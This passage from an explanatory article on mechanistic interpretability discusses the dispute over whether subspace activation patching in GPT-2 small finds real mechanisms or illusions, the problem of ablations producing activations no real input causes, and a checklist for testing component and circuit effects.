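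Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. The researchers searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

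Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the term "illusion" and see these results as facts about how networks represent information. They also apply the test to the toy network's $h_3$ direction, which everyone agrees is the right one. After they remove the disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the right direction.

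That calculation depends on the length of the direction. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, which weakens the patch. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1, and scaling the shortened direction back to that length makes the output 5 again, but the misleading direction then gives 5 too. Because the toy network has only one output, both directions lie along the same line once the disconnected part is removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real MLP, which has hundreds of outputs.

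The other objection is that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components carrying the same signal, so one that shifts the logits by half is important even if the answer stays the same. This is a fair point about logits, but it doesn't show that the direction is part of the model's normal computation. The strongest evidence that it isn't is the result for the whole MLP, which doesn't depend on the disputed test.

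### Activations that no input produces

Patching can also put a network into a state that no real text would cause. Some researchers ablate a component by replacing its activation with its average over many prompts. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a point that no input produces, so the later layers may respond to it in ways they normally wouldn't.

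An activation from another real prompt avoids this problem for the component itself, but its combination with the model's other activations may still be unnatural. For example, a head would not normally signal a repeated name when the text is about three different people. Patching a single direction adds another risk because the component's own activation then mixes values from two prompts. When Makelov and colleagues patched the direction in the layer 8 MLP, the MLP's output moved outside its range on ordinary prompts.

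The measured effect of an ablation also depends on which prompt supplies the replacement activations. McGrath and colleagues used activations from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially between them, so a result from a single replacement can be mostly noise.

### A checklist for component effects

1. Patch in both directions, and report the NIE, the TIE and the interaction, along with which prompt is the baseline. For 144 heads, this takes two ordinary runs and 288 patched runs per prompt pair.
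2. Vary the prompt pair. Include a larger edit as well as a minimal one, and report how much the effects differ between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit, the standard deviation of the NIE across prompts was larger than its average.
3. Test groups. Ablate the proposed circuit, then everything outside it, then both. If the first two effects don't add up to the third, the circuit and the rest of the network interact.
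4. Ablate the strongest components and measure the others again, since backups may appear only at this point.
5. When patching a direction, also patch the whole component. If only the direction has an effect, check whether the patch has activated a dormant path.
6. Use activations from several real prompts as replacements, and compare the patched activations with the range that ordinary prompts produce.
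7. Match the claim to the tests. Single-head tests can show that a head has an effect, but they can't establish that a circuit covers every causal pathway, one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu list.
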